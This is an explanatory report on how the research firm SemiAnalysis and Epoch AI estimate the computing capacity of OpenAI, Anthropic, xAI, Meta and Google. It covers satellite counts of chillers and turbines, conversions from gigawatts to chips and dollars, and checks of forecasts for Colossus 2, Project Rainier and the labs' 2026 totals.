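# Dylan Patel's estimates of how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google have

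## How SemiAnalysis estimates a lab's compute

Dylan Patel is the founder and chief executive of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the industry behind artificial intelligence (AI), from chip factories to data centres. Among other things, the firm sells estimates of compute, the computing capacity that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google have for training and running AI models. Analysts usually state compute in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, because a data centre's power supply limits how many chips it can run. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW).

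Patel moderated online hardware forums from the age of 12, spent two years as a quantitative analyst at a small risk firm and started SemiAnalysis as a blog in 2020, he says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*. He then went to more than 40 trade conferences a year, where engineers told him things no company publishes, such as who supplies whom and what a given chemical costs. The firm now has about 90 staff, many of them engineers or former hedge fund employees. More than 284,000 people read its newsletter each month, but the compute estimates are in fourteen databases that it sells separately to institutional buyers and lists in *The AI buildout, quantified*. The two most relevant here are the Datacenter Industry Model, which forecasts capacity building by building, and the Accelerator & HBM Model, which forecasts shipments of accelerators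 (chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium) and estimates how many each of more than 60 customers has.

There is a market for these estimates because the labs disclose so little. OpenAI has published its year-end power totals for 2023 to 2025, but the best figure that the research institute Epoch AI could find for Anthropic at the end of 2025 came from a memo in which OpenAI assessed its competitor for investors (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Google and Meta report spending for the whole company, not for their AI labs. Cloud companies own virtually all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so chip owners' accounts don't settle how much compute each lab has.

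### From a land record to a lab's megawatts

SemiAnalysis starts by looking for datacenter sites, which land purchases, zoning changes and county filings often reveal before anyone announces them. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 6,000 facilities and over 200 companies, with forecasts to 2032. The analysts also have to identify each site's tenant, which is hard because the developer of the building, the cloud company that leases it and the lab that runs models in it may be three different firms.

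Next, SemiAnalysis uses software to flag grading, foundations and steel in satellite pictures. Once the roof is on, its analysts measure the generator yards and the cooling plant. Cooling is a better guide than floor area, because nearly all the power that chips draw turns into heat, and a building can run only as many chips as it can cool. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives an example from New Jersey, where the developer DataOne had promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW by the end of 2025. In September an executive described the first 50 MW building as nearly ready. SemiAnalysis' images from that month showed chillers for only 25 MW going onto the roof, and on December 15 workers were still installing the second batch. The firm concluded that about 25 MW was live.

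The same method works for gas turbines. The power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that serves xAI had 27 turbines (about 495 MW) in February 2026 and 69 (over 1.2 GW) in July, according to the count in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026).

Some obstacles show up only in documents. In June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would begin delivering a campus in New Mexico to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues had been reading the permit files. In April Oracle had withdrawn its applications for gas turbines and switched to fuel cells, which still needed gas from an unbuilt pipeline. The state land office had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May the federal energy regulator had opened a full review. SemiAnalysis moved its date for first power to 2029, a forecast that can't be checked yet, though the filings behind it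 can be.

SemiAnalysis uses contracts and construction starts to estimate capacity further ahead. It counts the megawatts of capacity that hyperscalers (the largest owners of data centres, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) start building each quarter, along with their leases and power contracts. By its count, Microsoft signed for more than 10 GW in roughly the first seven months of 2026, after a pause that SemiAnalysis says it spotted in December 2024. Most of that capacity arrives in late 2027 and 2028.

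The analysts then check the pipeline of sites against chip shipments. They multiply each operator's expected deliveries by the power each chip draws and compare the total with the power available in the buildings that will be ready. An operator with more chips than powered space will bring its compute online later than its chip orders suggest. Patel gave an example in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview of March 2026. Early in the third quarter of 2025, his firm saw planned TPU production jump several times within six weeks. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack were also signing for data centres, so Patel inferred that Google had raised its orders largely to supply Anthropic. He called this inference "the narrative I've spun myself" from the supply chain data.

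The last step, assigning the capacity to a lab, is the least certain. SemiAnalysis gives its subscribers OpenAI's and Anthropic's megawatts building by building, divided between training and inference (running finished models for users), but satellite images can't show that division. A lab's total also depends on which capacity is counted. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and Patel includes the capacity they use for this when he forecasts Anthropic's total. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding such capacity may change its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25%.

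### Converting gigawatts into chips and dollars

Chips differ in speed, so analysts need a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. It counts any accelerator as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated speed. Epoch AI publishes the values needed for the conversion.

Take 1 GW of IT power, the power that the computing equipment alone draws. Nvidia's GB200 accounts for 1,833 watts at the level of the server. Epoch AI adds 14% for the rest of the computing equipment, which makes about 2,090 watts. One gigawatt divided by 2,090 watts is about 480,000 chips, and at 2.53 H100-equivalents each they amount to 1.2 million. The same arithmetic for two other chips gives quite different totals:

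| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 1 GW | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents in 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 688,000 | 1.00 | 0.69 million |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 478,000 | 2.53 | 1.21 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 1,148,000 | 0.66 | 0.75 million |

A gigawatt of Trainium2 holds more than twice as many chips as a gigawatt of GB200s but has less than two thirds of the rated speed. (The Trainium2 row is the least certain, since Amazon has not published official power figures.) Two labs with equal gigawatts can therefore have very different amounts of compute, and comparing them by chip count would make the one using Trainium2 look larger when it actually has less.

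The estimate also depends on whether a gigawatt means IT power or facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI uses a range of 1.1 to 1.7 for the ratio of facility power to IT power. If the gigawatt in the example were facility power, the GB200 total would fall to between 0.7 and 1.1 million.

Patel and his colleagues both use a figure of roughly $50 billion for the cost of building 1 GW of capacity, including chips. In March 2026, Patel estimated that renting 1 GW costs a lab roughly $10 billion a year. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the annual rent at around $12 billion, assuming $3 per GPU-hour, and at about $14 billion for what OpenAI pays Microsoft. The $12 billion figure is consistent with Epoch AI's values. A gigawatt holds about 450,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which would cost about $11.9 billion to rent for a year at $3 an hour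 each.

SemiAnalysis also converts dollars to watts, and estimates that OpenAI's $250 billion contract with Microsoft is for about 7 GW. This works only if the analyst knows the price per gigawatt-year. SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to charge $30 to $50 billion per gigawatt-year for large clusters at a few months' notice. At those rates, a given sum rents about a quarter to two fifths of the capacity it would at $12 billion per gigawatt-year.

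Capital expenditure is an even worse guide. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis forecast that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would together spend about $600 billion that year. Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Dylan Patel, divided this by the yearly rent per gigawatt and got close to 50 GW. Dividing by the construction cost per gigawatt gives 12 GW. Neither figure shows how much capacity the four companies will add in 2026, because much of the money pays for later years, and the companies paid for some of 2026's capacity in 2025. Google had planned to spend about $180 billion, and Dylan Patel said that a big part of it went on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029, and other parts on data centres for 2027 and down payments on power contracts. He expected America to add about 20 GW in 2026, only part of it from hyperscalers.

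Capex is also hard to compare across companies. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership, Amazon spends a large minority of its capex on warehouses and other retail infrastructure, while Oracle leases its data centres and spends the vast majority of its capex on computing equipment.

### Planned, built, running and used

Much of the disagreement over compute figures comes from people using one word for four quantities: planned capacity, finished buildings, working chips, and the compute a particular lab gets to use.

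Planned capacity is by far the largest figure and the least reliable. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests from large users for more than 410 GW, while the state's record peak demand was about 85 GW. One developer announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found no sign of work in satellite images. Their article rebuts press reports that half of the American capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Those reports were based on data from Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW that year and found only 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis replied that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, and that Sightline had counted speculative projects that SemiAnalysis's model places in 2028 or later. If SemiAnalysis is right, the cancellations were real but mostly removed capacity that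 was never going to open in 2026.

A data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so finished buildings lag years behind plans. Chips take less time to start running once they are delivered. Epoch AI assumes that they go live between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia books the sale. Even this shorter delay matters, because fleets are growing so fast that a large share of any company's chips arrived only recently. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, that 3.4 million of them were running, and that its lab Google DeepMind could use about 1.6 million. A headline could call any of these figures "Google's compute", although the largest is about three times the smallest.

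### The paywall, the clients and the public alternative

Outsiders cannot audit most of this. SemiAnalysis delivers the Datacenter Industry Model as an Excel workbook with quarterly updates, and a newsletter subscription does not include it. The public articles include charts from the model but omit much of the detail. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reports that two hyperscalers are driving a record number of construction starts but names them only to subscribers. Patel answered "Buy my data" when his podcast host asked how many gigawatts Google would have by the end of 2027.

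The public evidence of accuracy is therefore what the firm chooses to cite. Knuhtsen and colleagues say they caught some delays early, including one at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, where images from October 2025 showed several buildings without chillers. They add that their end-of-2026 forecast for the data centres that North American hyperscalers build themselves had moved by only about 1% in six months, and that they had predicted CoreWeave's 1.7 GW of active power for the end of 2026. These two forecasts are weaker evidence than they look, because a stable forecast can still be wrong and the CoreWeave prediction matched the company's own guidance for a date still six months away.

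The investor Brad Gerstner has publicly called the firm's forecast of 43 GW of new capacity in 2027 too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues replied with pictures of 40 campuses in advanced construction, which total over 24 GW and are due in 2027. If those open on time, Gerstner's guess is almost certainly too low. The rest of the forecast depends on several hundred other sites, which only subscribers can look up.

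SemiAnalysis sells the model to hyperscalers, chip and equipment makers, and investors, so it writes about its own customers and sells to people who trade on what it finds. Knuhtsen and colleagues claim all the largest technology companies as users, which would include Google and Meta, the owners of two of the labs. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among the companies that have contributed computing time to the firm's public benchmark of chip performance, and Patel values the donated hardware at more than $50 million. Abram Brown, in The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, describes Patel as a hybrid of media, tech and investing.

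Patel says he publishes unwelcome findings anyway. Days after Nvidia's chief executive praised him on stage in March 2026, he published a pessimistic note on the company's upcoming Rubin chips, and he says Nvidia once briefly barred him from its events. Under SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices*, staff need approval for every personal trade, a restricted list covers hundreds of chip and AI securities, and the firm issues no ratings or price targets. A licensed supervisory analyst reviews research for institutional investors before publication, but not the newsletter. These rules address insider trading much more directly than they address pressure from a large client, and no public evidence shows that such pressure has changed an estimate.

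Epoch AI also estimates labs' compute, and it publishes its code, assumptions and 90% intervals, whereas SemiAnalysis' public articles mostly give single figures. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, names Epoch AI's public data centre hub and SemiAnalysis' commercial model as two trackers that rely on satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes estimating a single site's IT power by counting the cooling units and the fans on each, then feeding the counts into a model. To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI starts from chip makers' revenue, divides it among customers using company statements and analysts' estimates, and runs the calculation many times with varying inputs to get a range. The intervals are wide. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, Epoch AI gives 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, even though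 OpenAI had disclosed its capacity in gigawatts.

The two sources are not fully independent, however. Epoch AI draws on SemiAnalysis for rental prices and for evidence of how much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to their AI labs. Agreement between the two on those points is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

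## xAI's Colossus and Anthropic's Project Rainier

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis published two articles estimating the compute at single campuses, largely from aerial pictures. One covers xAI's sites in Memphis, Tennessee, and the other covers Project Rainier, the group of data centres that Amazon is building for Anthropic. SpaceX (which has since bought xAI), Amazon and Anthropic later disclosed figures for the same sites, so outsiders can check these estimates better than most of the firm's work.

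### Counting chillers at Colossus 2

xAI's first campus, Colossus 1, occupies a former Electrolux building. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, put it at roughly 200,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s plus 30,000 GB200s, with about 300 MW of capacity. Epoch AI gives 340 MW. The gap is probably a matter of definition: at Epoch AI's wattages the servers alone come to about 310 MW, and its figure also includes networking and other equipment.

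The second campus was harder to estimate because xAI was still building it. xAI had bought a million-square-foot warehouse on March 7, 2025. In a picture from August 22, SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers and estimated that they provided roughly 200 MW of cooling, or about 1.7 MW each. It inferred that this was enough for about 110,000 GB200s. That is around 1,800 watts per chip, which covers only the server's power. With Epoch AI's allowance for other computing equipment, the same cooling would serve about 96,000 chips.

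The higher number turned out to be right. SpaceX's S-1, its IPO prospectus, describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Epoch AI had counted 121 chillers on September 8 and thinks the cluster was running by October 19. SemiAnalysis wrote that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. That is true of the cooling, but the chips took more than seven months.

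The August picture showed no substation and no turbines. The Greater Memphis Chamber had said in May that no turbines would go up in Memphis, and SemiAnalysis found turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI had bought a disused Duke Energy power plant there, and the state let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. Seven 35 MW turbines were already operating. Medium-voltage lines and Tesla batteries connected the plant to the data centre.

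SemiAnalysis based its forecast of more than 1 GW on the accounts of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out turbines. xAI accounted for 67% of Solaris's 1,700 MW order book, or 1,140 MW. About 240 MW of that was at Colossus 1, and a joint venture between the two companies would own the other 900 MW. Solaris expected to have over 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. It also had about 425 MW uncommitted, which SemiAnalysis thought xAI would take.

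An order book is good evidence about power, but it doesn't show whether the buildings and chips will be ready. It was unclear whether the warehouse was big enough for a gigawatt, and SemiAnalysis could only suggest possible solutions, such as adding a second storey or buying more land. xAI had also reserved the GPUs without having the money to pay for them.

The power arrived early. Cleanview estimated that Southaven had about 1.3 GW of generation from 59 turbines in mid-May 2026. In July, SemiAnalysis counted ten more turbines but about the same total power, so the two trackers must disagree about the turbines' size.

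### "For a single training cluster"

The xAI article also forecast that xAI's "total datacenter capacity for a single training cluster" would pass that of Meta's AI lab and Anthropic by the third quarter of 2025, which had two weeks left when the article was published. Capacity here means space ready for chips, and according to a note under the chart, there is a lag before the GPUs work. The article predicted that xAI would be training large models on the full site early in 2026 if it raised the money.

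The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* reported that Colossus 2 would surpass the two rivals' "compute capacity". It left out SemiAnalysis's restriction to a single cluster, though it added that OpenAI would stay well ahead. It also reported 110,000 NVL72 systems instead of 110,000 chips. An NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, so that would be nearly 8 million chips. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* reported 200 MW of power as "already up and running", but SemiAnalysis had counted cooling for 200 MW.

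xAI had much less compute than Anthropic, though a reader of these articles could easily conclude the opposite. xAI keeps most of its compute at two campuses, while Anthropic rents from several cloud companies at many sites. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, xAI had 635,000 working H100-equivalents and Anthropic had 1.19 million. The 90% intervals don't overlap, since xAI's ends at 787,000 and Anthropic's starts at 842,000.

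Epoch AI's figures don't clearly support the narrower claim either. The table compares Colossus 2 with Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which is the largest part of Project Rainier.

| Date | Colossus 2 (H100-equivalents) | New Carlisle (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 278,000 | 300,000 |
| January 2026 | 278,000 | 470,000 |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | 690,000 |
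| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 690,000 |
| November 2026 | 1,112,000 | 820,000 |

On these numbers, Colossus 2 overtook New Carlisle between April and June 2026, not in 2025. SemiAnalysis may have counted both Memphis campuses as one cluster, since together they had about 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, far more than New Carlisle had. If it counted finished buildings, the claim is harder to defend, because two weeks earlier the firm had reported more than 1.3 GW nearly complete at Amazon's campuses for Anthropic. The exact figures behind the chart are in the paid model.

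### Musk's gigawatt

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Epoch AI replied two days later that, even in winter, the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the GB200) at full power. Running that many would take about 1.15 GW. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, put the cooling capacity at 350 MW, an upper limit on what the site could run. Epoch AI's timeline lists only the first cluster as operating on January 13, with 239 MW of IT power, the same as in October.

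SpaceX's disclosures also contradict Musk. The company reported 1.0 GW of compute capacity as of March 31, 2026, and Epoch AI points out that the S-1 attributes about 1.0 GW to Colossus 1 and 2 "collectively". Subtracting Colossus 1 leaves about 0.7 GW for Colossus 2, ten weeks after Musk announced a gigawatt there.

Even 0.7 GW may be too high. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 490 MW in early April, after a second cluster of 110,000 chips came online. The S-1 lists 430 MW of servers for the two clusters, followed by an expansion of more than 400 MW that Epoch AI thinks was complete by mid-June. SpaceX's 1.0 GW figure therefore probably includes either some of the expansion or power that Epoch AI leaves out.

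Epoch AI's own forecasts were also too optimistic. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that New Carlisle would pass 1 GW of facility power in January 2026 and Colossus 2 in February. Epoch AI later estimated that New Carlisle reached that level around March and Colossus 2 between April and June.

The title of SemiAnalysis's September article called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt data centre in the world, and *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) still listed that claim among the firm's successes in November 2026. Epoch AI's data suggest that New Carlisle was first. New Carlisle also has more IT power, at 1,037 MW against 946 MW for Colossus 2 (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). But about a fifth of Epoch AI's power estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4, so a 10% gap can't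 settle which was first. SemiAnalysis was much more accurate about the number of chips in the first cluster than about where xAI stood against its rivals.

### Project Rainier and a million Trainium2 chips

In *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) described three Amazon campuses in the final stages of construction, with over 1.3 GW of IT capacity for training Anthropic's models. The largest would hold just under a million Trainium2 chips. They called this a bold bet on "a largely unproven chip".

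It attributes the bet to memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. A language model has to read its parameters from memory each time it produces a piece of text, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, requires generating a lot of text. SemiAnalysis considered Anthropic the lab most aggressively expanding its use of reinforcement learning.

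Nvidia's GB200 performs 2,500 trillion operations per second, about 3.7 times Trainium2's 667 trillion, and reads 8,000 gigabytes per second from memory, about 2.8 times Trainium2's 2,900. If a GB200 cost three times as much to buy and run, a dollar would buy more arithmetic from Nvidia but more memory bandwidth from Amazon. SemiAnalysis's cost model gave a similar result, with Nvidia well ahead on cost per unit of training arithmetic and Trainium2 highly competitive on cost per unit of bandwidth.

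If that is right, H100-equivalents understate Anthropic's compute, since they measure only arithmetic. A Trainium2 counts for 26% of a GB200 in H100-equivalents but has 36% of its bandwidth. Anthropic might have chosen Trainium2 regardless of bandwidth, though, because Amazon had invested $8 billion in the company and could supply chips in enormous numbers.

SemiAnalysis's forecast for New Carlisle, the largest campus, was about right, although it gave no date. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had around 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. By late March 2026 it had 690,000 H100-equivalents, which would be slightly over a million chips if they were all Trainium2.

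The 1.3 GW figure is easier to mistake for compute in use. At Epoch AI's estimate of 871 watts per chip, 1.3 GW would power about 1.5 million Trainium2s. Amazon had deployed only 1.4 million for all its customers by early 2026, and Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using over one million. So perhaps as much as a third of the campuses' space was still unused seven months after the article. Epoch AI's data show a similar pattern at two other Amazon sites, both in Mississippi, that Epoch lists under Anthropic. One had about 210,000 H100-equivalents from June 2025, but the other had none in October and 170,000 the following May.

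Satellite images can show that a building has a roof and cooling, but not whether the racks inside work. SemiAnalysis had warned that the campuses looked finished from the air but earned no meaningful revenue yet, partly because of problems assembling the Trainium systems.

The SemiAnalysis article also forecast for investors that the new campuses would push the growth of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, above 20% a year by the end of 2025. Amazon later reported growth of 20% for the third quarter and 24% for the fourth. The forecast was right, but it supports the chip estimates only indirectly, because AWS sells many other things and its reported growth rate doesn't separate out Trainium.

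### Anthropic moves into Colossus

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. The lease of Colossus 1 alone shifted about 280,000 H100-equivalents from xAI to Anthropic. An estimate by owner would still count this compute as SpaceX's, but an estimate by user has to switch it to Anthropic on the date of the lease. Epoch AI's table of the largest sites wrongly lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in rows for 2024, when xAI was training its own models there.

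SpaceX is also renting 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026, and it has a smaller deal with the start-up Reflection AI at $150 million. Epoch AI estimated the two campuses' capacity at about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Subtracting Colossus 1 leaves 1.1 million for xAI, and subtracting Google's chips as well leaves about 0.8 million. The 0.8 million still includes Reflection AI's share and whatever Anthropic uses at Colossus 2.

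Google's price works out to over $11 per GPU-hour, nearly four times the $3 that SemiAnalysis uses as a conservative market rate. That is $45 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt per year, near the top of SemiAnalysis's range for SpaceX. The Anthropic and Google deals both allow cancellation with 90 days' notice, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, so the split between owner and user could change again within a quarter.

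### The 10 GW forecast

In August 2026 Musk said SpaceX would add 6 to 8 GW in 2027, and possibly more than 10. Days later Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that SpaceX would have about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and about 10 GW built by the end of 2027.

Epoch AI's numbers make the first part plausible, if slightly early. It puts the two Colossus campuses at about 1.3 GW of IT power in November 2026 and expects a third building to bring them to almost 1.9 GW in late February 2027. SemiAnalysis gives about five months for a building it calls MiniHard, probably the same one, to go from first steel in March 2026 to 450–500 MW. SemiAnalysis may be counting the building as soon as it is finished, months before the chips run.

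The second part, going from 2 to 10 GW in a year, means adding about 670 MW every month. Colossus 2 took 15 months to reach 946 MW, so this is roughly ten times its average rate. It is also more than three times its rate from April to June 2026, when it grew fastest.

SemiAnalysis bases part of its case on SpaceX's speed so far, but overstates that speed by citing 122 days for "Colossus 1's 300MW". Epoch AI puts the site at only 139 MW in September 2024, about four months after construction began, and xAI added the rest later. SemiAnalysis also understates how long the investment would take to repay. It says rents of $30 to $50 billion per gigawatt-year would repay it in less than a year, but it puts the cost at $50 billion per gigawatt. At that cost, repayment would take a year at the highest rent and 20 months at the lowest, not counting running costs.

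The evidence of construction has improved since August. Knuhtsen and colleagues reported in November that SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction, including at its Starbase rocket site in Texas, and had raised its own target to about 13 GW. They had identified over 9 GW of sites, most of it not yet under construction, but only a little over 8 GW of power for them. They called the target possible, while the headline of Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* includes "analysts say target is realistic".

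Even if SpaceX builds all of it, xAI would get only part. SemiAnalysis assumes in its revenue forecast that SpaceX will rent out half of the compute it adds in 2027 and keep the rest for xAI's Grok models and for Cursor, the coding company it bought in 2026.

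## OpenAI and Anthropic's total compute and share of the world's supply

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from many suppliers, so an analyst can't total it from photos of one or two campuses. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. By the end of June it had also signed leases worth about $321 billion that had not yet started. SemiAnalysis therefore has to work from the labs' contracts, estimating how many gigawatts each one covers and when the supplier will deliver them.

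### Stargate and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI announced Stargate, its best-known building programme, with Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025. At the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe constructs the buildings, Oracle runs the computing equipment and OpenAI uses it. In October 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cited Abilene as proof that giant sites get built, and listed it among the sites that produced models such as GPT-6.

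The Oracle campus in New Mexico is also part of Stargate, and SemiAnalysis now expects it to get first power in 2029. The firm says its model showed the delay in April, two months before Oracle gave investors its 2027 date, but only subscribers could have seen the April entry. If SemiAnalysis is right, the campus will provide none of the capacity OpenAI plans to have in 2027.

OpenAI's $250 billion agreement with Microsoft, signed in October 2025, is harder to convert into gigawatts. SemiAnalysis puts it at about 7 GW, or $36 billion per gigawatt. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say OpenAI pays $14 billion per gigawatt per year, so $36 billion would cover roughly two and a half years' rent. But Patel says the vast majority of OpenAI's compute is on five-year deals, and $250 billion would rent only about 3.6 GW for five years. The 7 GW figure and a five-year term could both be right if much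 of the capacity arrives late in the contract. SemiAnalysis keeps its calculations in a paid product, the Tokenomics Model.

### From $60 billion of revenue to 4 GW

In March 2026 Patel estimated Anthropic's compute needs from its revenue growth. Anthropic had recently been adding $4 billion to $6 billion of annualised revenue a month. At $6 billion a month, it would add $60 billion over the remaining ten months of the year. Using the gross margins last reported in the press, Patel estimated that serving that revenue would take about $40 billion of compute, which would rent another 4 GW at $10 billion per gigawatt-year. Anthropic already had 2 to 2.5 GW, so he concluded that it needed to get well above 5 GW by the end of the year, even if its research and training fleet didn't grow.

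The margin is the weak step. Spending $40 billion to earn $60 billion leaves a gross margin of one third, yet SemiAnalysis says it had told subscribers in January that margins on inference were above 60%. At 60%, the same revenue would need only 2.4 GW. Anthropic's prospectus implies even less compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, says that less than a third of the first-half compute bill went on serving customers, or under $3 billion for $16.3 billion of revenue. At that ratio, $60 billion of revenue would need about 1.1 GW.

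Two of Patel's other assumptions were wrong in the opposite direction. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $30 billion at the end of March to over $65 billion by the end of July, much faster than the $6 billion a month he assumed. The research fleet also grew, whereas he assumed it would stay flat. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic projected training would cost more than twice as much as inference this year. Patel's total may therefore turn out about right, even though most of the growth went to research, which his calculation held constant.

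Patel forecast that Anthropic would have 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026, including the capacity that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell its models. He expected OpenAI to have roughly the same amount, though "a little bit higher". A few minutes earlier, he had said that OpenAI would have far more.

Patel also criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for buying compute too cautiously. Amodei had said he didn't want to risk bankruptcy if revenue grew at a different rate than he expected. OpenAI had signed enormous contracts before it had the money. Suppliers turned it away for about four months for that reason, but by March it had raised the money and secured the capacity. Patel thought Anthropic would now have to use lower-quality suppliers and pay more. He had seen AI labs sign for H100s at $2.40 an hour when the chips cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run.

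Patel was right about the price. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments, which it says costs "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Amended* that compute cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. Anthropic also admits in its prospectus that it has underestimated its compute needs.

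### The August update and the disclosed figures

Dylan Patel said in a second interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (August 2026), that OpenAI and Anthropic would both end the year above 5 GW. He estimated that OpenAI started the year with 2 GW and Anthropic with less than 2 GW. The table compares his figures with the others available.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Basis |
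|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | OpenAI's disclosure and its memo on competitors |
| Start of 2026 | 2 GW | under 2 GW | Patel, August |
| End of 2026 | slightly above Anthropic | 5–6 GW | Patel, March |
| End of 2026 | above 5 GW | above 5 GW | Patel, August |
| End of 2027 | "low double-digit" GW | 9.5 GW | OpenAI's internal forecast; Measured AI's projection |

The starting points are closer than they seem, because Patel counts Amazon's capacity as Anthropic's when it runs Anthropic's models, since Anthropic books the sales as revenue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including such capacity would raise Anthropic's total by about 25%, which would bring 1.4 GW to 1.75 GW. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models, but SemiAnalysis says a new agreement in April 2026 ended the 20% revenue share, so by Patel's reasoning the capacity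 Microsoft uses to run them should probably now count as Microsoft's.

OpenAI's spending supports his year-end figure. It reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. If its average capacity was the midpoint, 1.25 GW, it paid about $12.8 billion per gigawatt. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. At the same price, that would pay for an average of 3.9 GW. If OpenAI started the year at 1.9 GW and averaged 3.9 GW, it would finish near 6 GW.

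Anthropic looks more likely than OpenAI to miss the forecast. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, including $5.0 billion for short-term compute. If the long-term compute cost $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt-year and the short-term compute cost $30 billion to $50 billion, the range SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to charge, Anthropic rented about 2.0 to 2.6 GW on average that quarter. Adding 25% for the clouds' own sales gives 2.5 to 3.3 GW. That could be too low, because Amazon's and Google's chips may rent for less per gigawatt than Nvidia's, and some capacity will have arrived late in the quarter. Even allowing for that, Anthropic would have to add something like 2 GW in three months to pass 5 GW. More capacity is on the way, including a second SpaceX agreement and up to 1 GW of Trainium that Amazon aimed to bring online during 2026.

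Analysts of the prospectus have mostly measured Anthropic's future capacity in dollars, and their totals vary widely. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, dates $417 billion of that sum to a single deal signed on December 31, 2025. That can't be right, because Global Data Center Hub gives about $105 billion for all of Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases on that date. The amended filing of November 2 raised the total to about $895 billion. Of that, $214 billion is for commitments that Anthropic or a supplier could still cancel, or for which a supplier must first find financing, premises or permits. The analyst Nick Patience noted that by November 19, when Anthropic listed its shares, it could already end a $34.9 billion contract because the cloud company Lambda had missed a deadline for its lease.

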